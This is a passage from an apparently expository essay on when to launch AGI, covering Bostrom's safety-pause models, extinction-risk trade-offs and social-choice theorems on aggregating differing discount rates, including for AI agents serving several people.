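Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of rapid progress just after AGI becomes available, followed by diminishing returns. In the paper's scenarios, the risk first falls at 70% a year for weeks or months, then at 25% for about a year, then at 5% or 10% for several years, and finally at 2%.

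The formula for p* shows why this pattern leads to short pauses. With a 3% discount rate, doubled quality of life and no risk aversion, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 3% in the first stage, 12% in the second, 37% in the third (at 5% a year) and 53% in the last. A planner who starts with a risk of 30% would therefore pause through the early stages and launch when the rapid progress ended.

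If the planner can also speed up progress toward AGI, it is often best to do so and then use some of the time saved for a pause. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario where AGI would normally take five years, he gives an optimal launch date only 1.3 years from the start.

If researchers can learn how dangerous the system is, adjusting the launch date to what they learn is better than fixing it in advance. Bostrom models a planner who initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, and runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails such a test 30% of the time. These tests can reveal a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help the planner, who launches early after a run of passes and holds back after repeated failures.

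The death rate during the pause also matters. If new treatments were about to reduce age-related decline by 90%, people could wait 50 years for a safer AI at about the same personal risk as waiting less than ten years today. If half-finished AI systems made the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, the best pause would be shorter. Bostrom thinks the death rate is more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly, because new medicines take years to pass trials and reach most of the world.

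These models assume that somebody can choose the launch date. In practice, a badly designed pause could drive research into secret programmes or less careful countries, or let computing power build up and cause a more abrupt jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. Bostrom points out that a temporary pause might also become permanent even if nobody changed their mind, because each new generation of healthy officials might have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. He is more favourable to a leading company using its head start for extra safety work, since that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But leads are now only a few months, so such a pause would be brief.

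### Who gains from an earlier date

The death rate of 1/40 is an average over people with very different life expectancies. Suppose AI only lengthens lives, nobody discounts the future, and the risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year. Someone with ten years left to live would launch within a month, while someone with sixty years left would wait 13 years. This understates the gap because the model gives each person a constant chance of dying each year. Most young people are very unlikely to die in the next decade, so they lose less by waiting than the model implies.

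Like Jones, Bostrom expects people whose lives are bad now to accept more risk, and concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. This conclusion is based on their own interests, and may not match what they would say if asked. For example, an old woman might prefer a later launch for her grandchild's sake, though the grandchild might prefer an earlier one for hers.

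A planner who gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner. Bostrom argues that poor people have fewer years left on average, although the younger populations of poor countries narrow the gap.

The conclusion changes if a life of about seventy years is already complete and further years add little. The young would then have the strongest claim to protection, and the planner would wait longer. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because AI might restore old people to full health. Even without that prospect, old people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

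### Leaving out future generations

The person-affecting calculation ignores the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) instead balances the risk of launching against the risk that humanity dies out from other causes while it waits. If those other dangers have a yearly probability h and a successful launch would end them, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to h/(k + h).

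With h at 0.1% and the same 50% starting risk and 10% rate of progress, humanity should wait 39 years and launch at a risk of 1%, whereas the person-affecting planner launched after 9.5 years at a risk of 19%. The two views conflict sharply because more than 60% of the people alive at the start would have died by the later date. Binder still found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that it would be rational for selfish decision-makers to accept larger risks.

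People who care mainly about themselves but also a little about posterity could avoid much of the extinction risk by giving up a moderate amount of life expectancy. In the example without discounting, the best launch date gives existing people about 900 years of life expectancy. If they gave up a tenth of that, they could wait another ten years, and the risk of extinction would fall from 19% to 7%.

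The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the restriction to existing people. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of publishing an argument for haste while keeping the option of disowning it as a mere exercise. Häggström holds that scholars are responsible for what they choose to study first, especially when the impersonal analysis may come too late to matter.

Bostrom has answered similar objections from readers by saying that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complex ethics, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. Several of Bostrom's earlier papers worked out the implications of the impersonal view. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, already lists the argument for speed as a consequence of the person-affecting view. Bostrom also warns at the start of the online version of the paper that other important factors would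 affect which date is best overall. These points answer the charge of inconsistency, but the calculation can't settle the policy for anyone who thinks that humanity's survival matters in itself.

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors live 1,400 years in both cases. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous, yet it at least leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom has replied by appealing to values that the model leaves out: deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to proceed is not, and the second bargain produces extremely unequal outcomes.

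Häggström also argues that the model misjudges what existing people want. It counts only the length and quality of their lives, but many people also want humanity to continue, and Häggström suspects that most would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000. Overruling them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalism. Häggström would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. The objection about consent would hold even if every number in the model were right, because nobody gains the right to impose something on people by calculating that it is good for them.

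### Whether faster growth could be safer

Concern for future generations can favour faster progress. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) considers a world in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology. The total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time spent at the dangerous levels. Stopping progress would leave the world facing the same yearly risk forever, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain. A world reset to 1924, for example, would be safer at first but would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

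A second reason for speed is that a society with a γ above 1 will give up more consumption for safety as it gets richer. The yearly risk first rises as dangerous technologies appear, then falls as people pay to control them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that humanity then has some chance of surviving indefinitely, whereas catastrophe is eventually certain if γ is 1 or less. They also find that a permanent increase in wealth affects safety policy in much the same way as a proportional cut in the discount rate, so an impatient society may become as careful as a poorer, more patient one if it grows rich enough.

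These results concern dangers that come from having a technology, whereas the danger of a launch comes from the step itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed has no effect on total risk if each new step carries a fixed risk however quickly people take it, as in Jones's models. Otherwise, moving faster can raise or lower total risk, depending on whether taking several steps at once adds to the danger and on how governments respond.

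The argument also assumes that safety measures speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on its own schedule, and accelerating only the dangerous technology makes catastrophe certain when humanity might otherwise have survived. Bostrom's model similarly assumes that the risk falls as time passes, regardless of how fast the rest of technology advances. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI therefore depends on the factual question of whether safety researchers would keep making progress during a delay or slow down with everyone else.

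The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. This is an argument against halting technology in general, but not against delaying one dangerous system. In a simulation in the 2024 version, moving all technology forward by ten years raises humanity's chance of long-term survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%. By comparison, in the earlier example of an AI with a 50% risk that falls at 10% a year, delaying the launch by one year would reduce the risk by almost five percentage points.

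## Why a planner who weighs everyone's patience does not keep to its plans

Jones and Bostrom each give their planner a single discount rate. A planner who acts for people with different rates has to combine them, and economists first ran into this problem when they tried to evaluate public works. Feldstein's *The Social Time Preference Discount Rate in Cost Benefit Analysis* (1964) mentions the choice between nuclear and conventional power stations. A nuclear station costs more to build and less to run, so patient taxpayers have more reason to want one than impatient taxpayers do. Jackson and Yariv recount that Feldstein and Stephen Marglin, who wrote on the subject a year earlier, both found it hard to derive one fixed discount rate for such a group and suggested that a sensible rate might have to vary over time.

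Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, proved that a planner who respects unanimity can rank policies the same way every year and still keep to its plans only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Zuber's planner can give each person a separate stream of consumption, and so has to rank every way of sharing goods out as well as every way of timing them. Jackson and Yariv (2015) proved that the problem remains when the planner chooses one stream for everybody, as with the date of an AI launch, even though people then have fewer policies to agree about and unanimity constrains the planner less.

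### A safety pause abandoned on arrival

Suppose a planner adds up, with equal weights, the utilities of the two household members with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. Jackson and Yariv give this planner a choice between 10 units of utility for each member now and 15 units each one period later. We can read the 10 as the benefit of launching an AI as soon as it is ready, and the 15 as the benefit of launching it after another year of safety work. In each sum below, the impatient member's figure comes first.

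| When the planner decides | Launch when ready | Launch after a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI is ready | 10 + 10 = 20 | 7.5 + 12 = 19.5 |
| One year earlier | 5 + 8 = 13 | 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35 |

A year before the AI is ready, the planner prefers to pause before launching it and promises to do so. When the AI is ready, the planner launches it immediately, despite having learned nothing new.

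The impatient member wants an immediate launch at both dates, and the patient member wants the pause at both. Judged at the later date, the impatient member loses 2.5 units from the pause and the patient member gains 2. Judged a year earlier, the loss is 1.25 and the gain is 1.6, because a year's discounting halves the impatient member's loss but reduces the patient member's gain by only a fifth.

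The planner promises a pause a year ahead and then abandons it only if the later launch is worth between 14.6 and 15.4 units to each member. If the launch were worth less, the planner would not promise the pause, and if it were worth more, the planner would keep the promise. The range is wider for promises made further in advance, and for very distant ones it runs from 12.5 to 15.4.

The planner for Ruth and Tom, whose discount factors are 0.80 and 0.95, can also fail to keep to its plan. With their totals multiplied by 1 − δ, Ruth gained 0.27 and Tom lost 0.23 from launching at once instead of waiting a year, so the planner launched. Now suppose the AI won't be ready until next year. Seen from today, Ruth's gain shrinks by a fifth to 0.214, while Tom's loss shrinks by a twentieth to 0.219. Tom's loss is now slightly larger, so the planner plans to wait a year once the AI is ready. But when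 next year comes, the gain and loss are 0.27 and 0.23 again, and the planner launches at once.

Making a plan and then abandoning it can leave everyone worse off than never making it. Suppose the household's pause needs some preparation this year, which takes 0.1 units from each member. The planner goes ahead with the preparation, because the pause looks better by 0.35 units in total and preparing for it takes away only 0.2. Next year it launches immediately anyway. Both members would have preferred an immediate launch without the wasted preparation, so a planner who respected unanimity in each year's decision has followed a course that both would have rejected. Pakhnin calls a planner naive if it recalculates the best plan each year, and sophisticated if it allows for its own later changes of mind. A sophisticated planner would avoid losing the 0.2 units, but it still couldn't achieve the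 pause unless it could commit itself in advance.

### A launch that is always a year away

By the same arithmetic, the planner can postpone a launch forever. Suppose that each member loses 12 units of utility in the first year after a launch, perhaps because the AI disrupts their work, and gains 18 units the year after. A launch today is worth −12 + 9 = −3 to the impatient member and −12 + 14.4 = +2.4 to the patient one, a total of −0.6. A launch next year is worth −1.5 and +1.92, a total of +0.42, so the planner schedules it for then. When next year comes, the planner faces the same figures and postpones the launch by another year.

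The planner keeps postponing the launch even if it can pick any date. The best date is three years away, when the total peaks at 0.85, and a year later the best date is again three years away. Even a planner that knows it will always have these preferences has no reason to launch today, because launching today is worse than never launching.

In both examples the planner makes plans that suit the patient member but acts in ways that suit the impatient one. This can make a launch earlier or later than planned, depending on when its benefits and harms arrive. The planner tends to launch an AI ahead of schedule if it brings immediate benefits, and to postpone it indefinitely if it requires a painful transition. A government that repeatedly postpones a launch, or drops a pause it had announced, may never have meant what it said, but a sincere government that gave its citizens equal weight every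 year could behave in the same way.

### Why the planner is more patient about the distant future

The planner starts by giving the household's members equal weight, but each member's discounting reduces the weight on their utility in later years. This weight falls much faster for the impatient member.

| Years ahead | Weight on impatient member's utility | Weight on patient member's utility | Patient member's share | Planner's discount factor for the following year |
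|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 62% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 72% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.328 | 91% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.107 | 99% | 0.80 |

The planner's discount factor in any year is an average of 0.5 and 0.8, weighted by the shares in the table. It starts halfway between the two and rises towards 0.8. Different starting weights would change how fast it rises but not its limit. Even if the planner gave the patient member a starting weight of just 1%, that member would have more than half of the total weight on anything ten or more years away. For a technology whose effects may last for centuries, the most patient people in the population largely determine how the planner values the distant effects, however few those people are.

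This pattern is a collective form of present bias, which means being more impatient about trade-offs that are close than about the same trade-offs further off. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, prove that it appears whenever a planner adds up utilities with positive weights on at least two people who differ in patience. Most of the volunteers who acted as planners in their laboratory also showed it. The proof assumes that everyone has the same utility function, so only differences in patience can cause the bias.

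A striking case arises when discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a large population. The planner's weight on year t is then the average of δ^t over that range:

∫₀¹ δ^t dδ = 1/(1 + t)

The planner's weights on successive years, starting with this one, are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Next year counts half as much as this year, but year ten counts ten elevenths as much as year nine. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting, and often use it to describe people who mean to save or exercise and then don't. The planner behaves like them even though everyone in the population would keep to their own plans. Multiplying each person's total by 1 − δ changes the weights to 1, 1/3, 1/6, 1/10 and so on, but the planner is still more patient about distant years than near ones.

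A small group of very impatient people can have a similar effect. If a fifth of the population cares only about the current year and everyone else has a discount factor of 0.9, the planner's discount factor is 0.72 between this year and next and 0.9 from then on. The 0.72 factor counts against a pause that starts today but not against one that starts next year, so the planner always has a reason to prefer the later start.

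Estimates of a society's discount rate from its collective choices depend on the time horizon. For the household, the estimate would be 54% a year from choices between this year and next, and 34% a year from choices between this year and ten years from now. Both estimates are correct, but the planner does not use either rate throughout. Using the 54% rate to model a launch with distant benefits would greatly understate how much the household values those benefits.

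The examples so far have ignored that real people are often present-biased themselves. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) allows for this in groups whose members can be ranked by how quickly their impatience declines with distance into the future. It finds that the group's impatience always declines faster than that of the member whose impatience declines most slowly. If two people discount hyperbolically, giving year t weights of 1/(1 + 0.25t) and 1/(1 + t), the patient person's share of the total weight approaches 80% but never exceeds it. Unlike in the earlier examples, the impatient person therefore never loses all influence.

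The same pattern occurs with private goods, even though people can trade them. As Pakhnin explains, a planner who divides consumption by maximizing a weighted sum of people's utilities will eventually give almost everything to the most patient. Suppose a planner starts Ruth and Tom with equal shares of the income from AI and fixes all later shares today. Both have log utility, so each person's share is proportional to their discounted weight, and after twenty years Ruth would get about 3%. Her small share follows from her own preference for consuming early, but she may not see it that way twenty years later. If the planner instead recalculated the division every year with equal weights, it would abandon the plan and give each of them half.

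### Any consistent planner copies one person

Instead of adding up utilities, a planner could choose whatever is best for the worse-off member, after multiplying each member's total by 1 − δ. This planner also breaks its plan in the household's choice between 10 units and 15 units a year later. Two years before the AI is ready, launching without a pause would leave the worse-off member with 1.25 units and pausing would leave them with 0.94, so the planner intends to launch. When the AI is ready, the figures are 2 and 2.4, so the planner pauses. The inconsistency is now in the opposite direction, because the planner is more cautious than it planned to be.

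Jackson and Yariv set out to find whether any rule at all would do better. Their theorem concerns a finite number of people who share one stream of consumption. Each person has a constant discount factor between 0 and 1, and a smooth utility function that rises with consumption. The planner has a collective utility function, which assigns a number to every possible stream. Jackson and Yariv ask three things of it:

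- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one stream to another, the planner must too.
- Smoothness: small changes in consumption have small effects on the planner's number, without jumps or kinks. (Formally, the function is twice continuously differentiable.)
- Consistency: adding the same first year to the front of two streams does not change which is better, and nor does changing what happens in years when the two streams are identical.

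Under these conditions, the planner's discount factor must equal that of some member of society. If people with the same discount factor also have the same utility function, the planner must use that function too, which makes its ranking dictatorial.

The proof begins with a result that Tjalling Koopmans published in 1960. Suppose that adding the same first year to two plans, which delays everything else by a year, never changes how the planner ranks them. The planner must then trade year one against year two on the same terms as year two against year three, and so on. Koopmans showed that a continuous ranking with these properties must take the discounted-utility form, with a single, constant δ. The equal-weight planner fails this requirement because its discount factor rises from 0.65 to 0.80. To rule out a planner that chooses one compromise value of δ and keeps to it, Jackson and Yariv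 also have to show that every compromise violates unanimity.

If the household's planner used a discount factor of 0.9, higher than either member's, it would prefer 12 units next year to 10 now, though both members would rather have the 10. If it used 0.4, lower than either member's, it would prefer 10 units now to 21 next year, though both would rather wait. That leaves factors between the two members' own, including their average.

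### Why an average discount factor overrides everyone

A planner who always used the average discount factor of 0.65 would keep to its plans, but it would reject some policies that both members want. One example is a policy that changes everyone's utility by +41 this year, −130 next year and +100 the year after.

| Discount factor | This year | Next year | Year after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
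| 0.5 (impatient member) | +41 | −65 | +25 | +1 |
| 0.8 (patient member) | +41 | −104 | +64 | +1 |
| 0.65 (average) | +41 | −84.5 | +42.25 | −1.25 |

The members accept the policy for different reasons. The impatient one mainly likes the early gain and discounts the loss that follows, while the patient one minds the loss more but puts a high value on the final gain. The average planner minds the loss more than the impatient member does and values the final gain less than the patient member does, so neither reason is strong enough to make it accept the policy. A planner who added up the members' totals would approve, since each total is 1 and the sum is 2, but that planner does not keep to its plans.

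Jackson and Yariv's proof contains a general recipe for such policies. If the planner's factor is δ, change utility by 1 this year, by −2/δ next year and by 1/δ² the year after. For someone with a discount factor d, the total is

1 − 2d/δ + d²/δ² = (1 − d/δ)²

The square is positive unless d equals δ, so the change benefits every member whose factor differs from the planner's and is neutral for the planner. If the first year's gain is then reduced very slightly, the planner rejects the change while those members still want it. The same construction works for any compromise factor, so the planner can avoid the conflict only by choosing one of the members' own factors.

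The last step of the proof shows that a planner who respects unanimity must also copy Tom's utility function. Suppose the planner has adopted Tom's discount factor but values extra consumption differently from Tom. Then there are two levels of consumption at which Tom would accept a trade between years that the planner would refuse. Jackson and Yariv combine a very small trade of this kind with the three-year change above, which pleases everyone except Tom and leaves him and the planner indifferent. Everyone, including Tom, now wants the combined change, so the planner violates unanimity by refusing it.

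An average planner can overrule people even when the decision isn't close. The gains and losses almost cancel out in the first example, but the conflict can be much larger over longer periods. Suppose a launch gives everyone 10 units this year, takes away 60 in the third year from now, when many lose their jobs, and gives them 2,000 in the twentieth. The impatient member values this at +2.5 and the patient member at +2.3. A planner with a factor of 0.65 values it at −6.1 and refuses.

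This affects economic models of AI such as Bostrom's, whose planner has a 3% discount rate and keeps to its plans. If such a planner represents people whose rates differ, it either adopts the preferences of the people whose rate is exactly 3% or would reject some policies that everyone wants. A typical rate may still be a reasonable choice, but it does not combine everyone's preferences neutrally.

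An average does respect unanimity in simpler settings. If there are only two years to consider, or if each policy delivers a single payoff on one date, a planner using any discount factor between the members' own will agree with them whenever they agree with each other. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021) show in *Decreasing impatience* that, for single payoffs, the geometric average is the only rule that meets a consistency condition and several standard requirements. For the household, that average is about 0.63. They acknowledge that applying unanimity to whole streams of payoffs would bring back the conflict that Jackson and Yariv identified.

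Jackson and Yariv find that a planner can be consistent without copying any one person's preferences if any two policies differ only by shifting consumption in one direction, either earlier or later. Suppose Ruth and Tom must choose between launching an AI system now and waiting a year, where waiting brings a loss this year and a small gain in every later year. People above a certain level of patience would wait, and people below it would launch. If Ruth and Tom agreed, everyone with a discount factor between theirs would agree with them, so a planner who used their average factor would not overrule them both on that question. This reasoning fails for policies that bring gains, then losses, then gains again, such as a fast launch followed by a costly shutdown and a safer relaunch.

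### What the theorem leaves open

The result depends on people differing in patience. If everyone has the same discount factor, a planner can average their utility functions and meet all of Jackson and Yariv's conditions without simply adopting one person's preferences. Ruth and Mei both have a factor of 0.80 and differ only in how much they value great wealth. A planner who added up their utilities would keep to its plans, including a plan to pause. The problem arises when Tom joins them, because he is more patient than either. If the planner then used a factor of 0.80 to stay consistent, it could still balance Ruth's and Mei's preferences but would have to ignore Tom's.

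The theorem also doesn't show how much this problem matters in practice. A planner who weighs everyone's patience may go decades without facing a choice that would make it abandon a plan. Such choices are more common when people differ widely in patience and when the planner makes its plans far in advance. The theorem doesn't cover societies that decide without a collective utility function. Under majority voting, for example, the problem is cycles in the group's preferences instead of broken plans.

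The most important limitation of Jackson and Yariv's result is that their consistency condition compares streams at a single date, whereas time consistency ordinarily means that the planner sticks to a plan from one date to the next. They remark in a note that the two ideas are similar if the planner evaluates streams in the same way in every period. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that the whole conclusion depends on that assumption. They distinguish time consistency from stationarity and time invariance. A ranking is stationary if, at a given date, postponing two options by the same delay does not change which is preferred. It is time-invariant if the planner ranks future streams in the same way whatever the date. Any two of the three properties imply the third.

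In the pause example, the household's planner would launch immediately if the AI were ready now, but would pause if the AI were going to be ready next year. The planner makes both judgements today. They show that its ranking is not stationary, but it has not yet abandoned a plan. It does so next year, when it gives the members equal weight again, treats that year as the new starting point, and launches instead of pausing.

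In a 1964 paper, Koopmans and his co-authors warned that stationarity concerns only today's ranking and implies nothing about the ranking that will apply a year later. A planner could have a stationary ranking every year and still break its plans. Pakhnin gives the example of a planner whose discount factor is constant within each year's ranking but changes from one year to the next, as might happen if voters replaced a patient government with an impatient one.

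Jackson and Yariv's proof shows that a planner who respects unanimity and takes account of more than one person's patience cannot be stationary, so it must either break its plans or rank outcomes differently as time passes. Zuber makes the corresponding assumption explicit by requiring that the planner's ranking not depend on history. Miyagishima (2023) doubts that this requirement suits a society, even if it suits an individual, because a fair judgement may depend on what each person has already received. To keep its promise of a pause, the household's planner would have to give the patient member more weight than the impatient one next year, although it counts them equally today.

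## Restoring consistent plans by shifting weights or consulting future generations

Millner and Heal calculate how much weight the household's planner must shift towards the patient member to keep its promise of a pause. Their planner respects unanimity, takes account of everyone and keeps to its plans, but it no longer ranks policies the same way every year. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, instead propose a planner whose ranking never changes, but which can refuse something that everyone alive wants if later generations would object.

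### Weights that change with the date

The household's planner breaks its plan because its ranking is not stationary and the planner returns to equal weights every year. To be time-consistent, it must give up time invariance and let the weights change with the date.

We can work out which weights would make it pause. Suppose person i has weight wᵢ today. Utility that arrives t years after next year is t + 1 years away, so it counts for wᵢδᵢ^(t+1) in today's total. If the person's weight next year is wᵢ′, the same utility will then count for wᵢ′δᵢ^t. The two totals rank every possible plan in the same way only if the new weights are proportional to wᵢδᵢ. After τ years, each person's weight must therefore be

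wᵢ(τ) = wᵢ(0)δᵢ^τ / Σⱼ wⱼ(0)δⱼ^τ

where the denominator makes the weights add up to one.

The household's members start with equal weights and have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. A year later their weights are 38% and 62%. The pause is now worth 0.385 × 7.5 + 0.615 × 12 = 10.27 units, compared with 10 for launching at once, so the planner keeps its promise. After ten years the patient member's weight is about 110 times the impatient member's.

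Millner and Heal chose these weights to make the planner consistent. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives the same rule from a model of a group that owns its capital jointly. Each year the group decides how much to save and how to share out the rest. If its choices never leave a way to make one member better off without making another worse off, each member's weight is multiplied every year by the ratio of their own discount factor to the group's. The group's factor is the weighted average of its members' factors. For the household, it is 0.65 in the first year, 0.68 in the second and 0.72 in the third. The planner with equal weights had the same figures but starts again from 0.65 every year, while Alcalá's group moves on to the next figure.

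Equivalently, the planner can keep everyone's weight fixed and judge each person's whole life, including past years, as it looked on the starting date. Nobody can change the past, so only future years affect the planner's choices, and those years carry the factor δᵢ^τ. Millner and Heal point out that we can't tell from people's own choices whether this is the right way to measure their welfare. Someone with a constant discount factor behaves the same whether or not past pleasures still count for them. Choosing between a consistent planner and a time-invariant one is therefore an ethical decision.

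### The twins and the oil field

Millner and Heal use two stories to compare time-invariant and time-consistent planners. In the first, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at sixty, and a planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, so ten years later Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A time-invariant planner sees two seventy-year-olds, one richer than the other, and divides what is left equally again, while a time-consistent planner lets Bertha keep her savings. Millner and Heal expect most people to side with Bertha, because Ada has already had the benefit of her share.

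In the other story, a nation discovers an oil field that will pay for public goods for generations. Some citizens want to extract the oil quickly and others want to leave more for their descendants. The citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. Millner and Heal think time invariance is the more realistic assumption here, since each generation will decide again and has no reason to adopt the weights of people who are now dead. This is a prediction about politics, and they don't claim that it would be fair.

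The main reason for siding with Bertha is that Ada's impatience brought her ten years of high spending. A safety pause of a year or two resembles the twins' case in that the population hardly changes, but it gives impatient people no such benefit. In the household, both members receive the same things in the year before the AI is ready, and the impatient member loses weight only because a year has passed. A government could make the cases more alike by giving impatient people something extra at the start, such as an early share of the income from AI, in return for less influence over the launch date.

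The people in charge also change much faster than the population. A government elected halfway through a pause answers to a different majority and may see no reason to use its predecessor's weights. AI policy resembles the oil field in this respect, more so if the launch is decades away. Shifting weights may therefore be a better guide to what a fair planner would do than to what governments will do.

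### AI systems that serve several people

Shifting weights are easier to build into a machine than to impose on a government through a constitution. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) considers AI agents that act for several people, such as a household robot that serves a couple. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a numerical reward for each action. The reward is usually Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened before. Pitis proves that no Markovian reward function can combine the preferences of people with different discount factors if the agent is to keep to its plans, follow expected utility and be indifferent whenever everyone it serves is indifferent.

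The paper illustrates the problem using an agent with two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same figures, so it plays again, and it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three outcomes.

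Pitis proposes the same remedy as Millner and Heal. After the first day, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Starting work is then worth 2.70, while playing for another day before working is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work. The agent only has to remember one extra number for each objective.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to a launch decision. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they renovate it, each pays $1 million and earns nothing that year, then earns $6 million a year afterward. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table shows each plan's value to them in millions of dollars.

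| Years before renovating | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice wants to renovate at once and Bob never wants to, but the highest total comes from waiting exactly two years. An agent that looked only at the hotel's present state and recalculated every year would always want to wait another two years, so it would never renovate. An agent that counts the years can carry out the best plan. Bahmani and colleagues prove that counting the years is always enough to carry out the best plan, and that a computer can find this plan efficiently unless some discount factors are extremely close together. Finding the best plan for an agent without memory is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and that plan may still be worse than the best plan for an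 agent that counts.

These results show that the technical obstacle to a consistent AI agent is small. The designer still has to decide whether it is fair for the agent to give Bob's preferences less and less weight.

### The impatient lose their say

Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, support this objection with an extreme case in which one person is patient and the other cares only about today. The second person would give up all later consumption for a little more now, so a planner who respects unanimity gives them nothing from tomorrow onwards. The planner must still give them nothing when tomorrow comes, and Hayashi and Lombardi doubt that a planner could or should do this. They also object that time consistency becomes trivial once the planner's ranking may change with the date, because a society could adopt any ranking on the first day and promise to follow it.

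Even before the weights shift, patient people have most of the influence over distant outcomes. If a policy will give each member of the household 1,000 units of utility in ten years, the average of their valuations today is 54 units, but someone with their average discount factor would value it at only 13. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, find the same effect among 79,273 people in 76 countries. They estimate each person's time preferences and use them to value the harm from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. The average of these values is six times the value for a person with average preferences, and up to 200 times in some variants.

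Uncertainty can add to the effect. In *Random Discounting and Assessment of Intertemporal Projects*, Ma (2025) finds that society's discount rate falls considerably faster with distance into the future when people are unsure of their own discount factor and overweight small probabilities, as many experimental subjects do. Impatient people never regain their influence under Millner and Heal's weights, whereas under equal weights they regain it each year over whatever is about to happen.

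A society might accept this if it had a better reason than having once agreed to it. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, illustrates this with Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Each starts the summer with two units of food. The ant eats one and saves one, while the grasshopper eats both, so only the ant's unit is left in winter. Splitting it would give the grasshopper two and a half units over the year and the ant one and a half, which nobody would have called fair in the summer. But Hayashi says that if we refuse to split it only because the matter was settled in the summer, we are no more than a "slave" of the past.

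Hayashi therefore requires, beyond consistency, that any principle the planner relied on at the start also hold in its own right for every later judgement. A planner who adds up utilities can meet this condition, and its weights then follow Millner and Heal's formula, which depends on the date but not on how well anyone has lived. If the planner also dislikes inequality, the weights depend on the past too, and people count for more the worse they have fared so far. This gives the planner a reason to favour the ant. It also gives impatient people some protection if they have not had the early benefits meant to offset their shrinking weight.

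*Time-consistent fair social choice* (Miyagishima, 2023) supports this use of the past. A planner who respects unanimity and keeps to its plans cannot also follow a rule of always reducing inequality regardless of what people have already consumed, even if everyone is equally patient. A rule that takes past consumption into account avoids the conflict.

Political opposition may defeat even a well-founded plan. Hayashi, Kiguchi and Takeoka (2023), in *Temptation and self-control for the impure benevolent planner*, expect that the less patient majority will eventually object to a plan that serves the most patient few, and that the planner will be tempted to give in. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) considers a similar problem in a firm whose shareholders have different discount rates, and whose planner would therefore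 change its mind about dividends. It looks for an equilibrium policy, which gives up the best plan for one that the planner will have no reason to abandon later.

### When to start counting

The formula also needs a starting date, which can change the decision. If the household starts counting on the day the AI is ready, its members have equal weights, and a one-year pause is justified only if the later launch is worth more than 15.4 units to each of them. If the household started counting ten years earlier, 12.6 units is enough. The later launch is worth 15 units to each member, so the planner launches immediately in the first case and pauses in the second, even though the people, the AI and the danger are the same.

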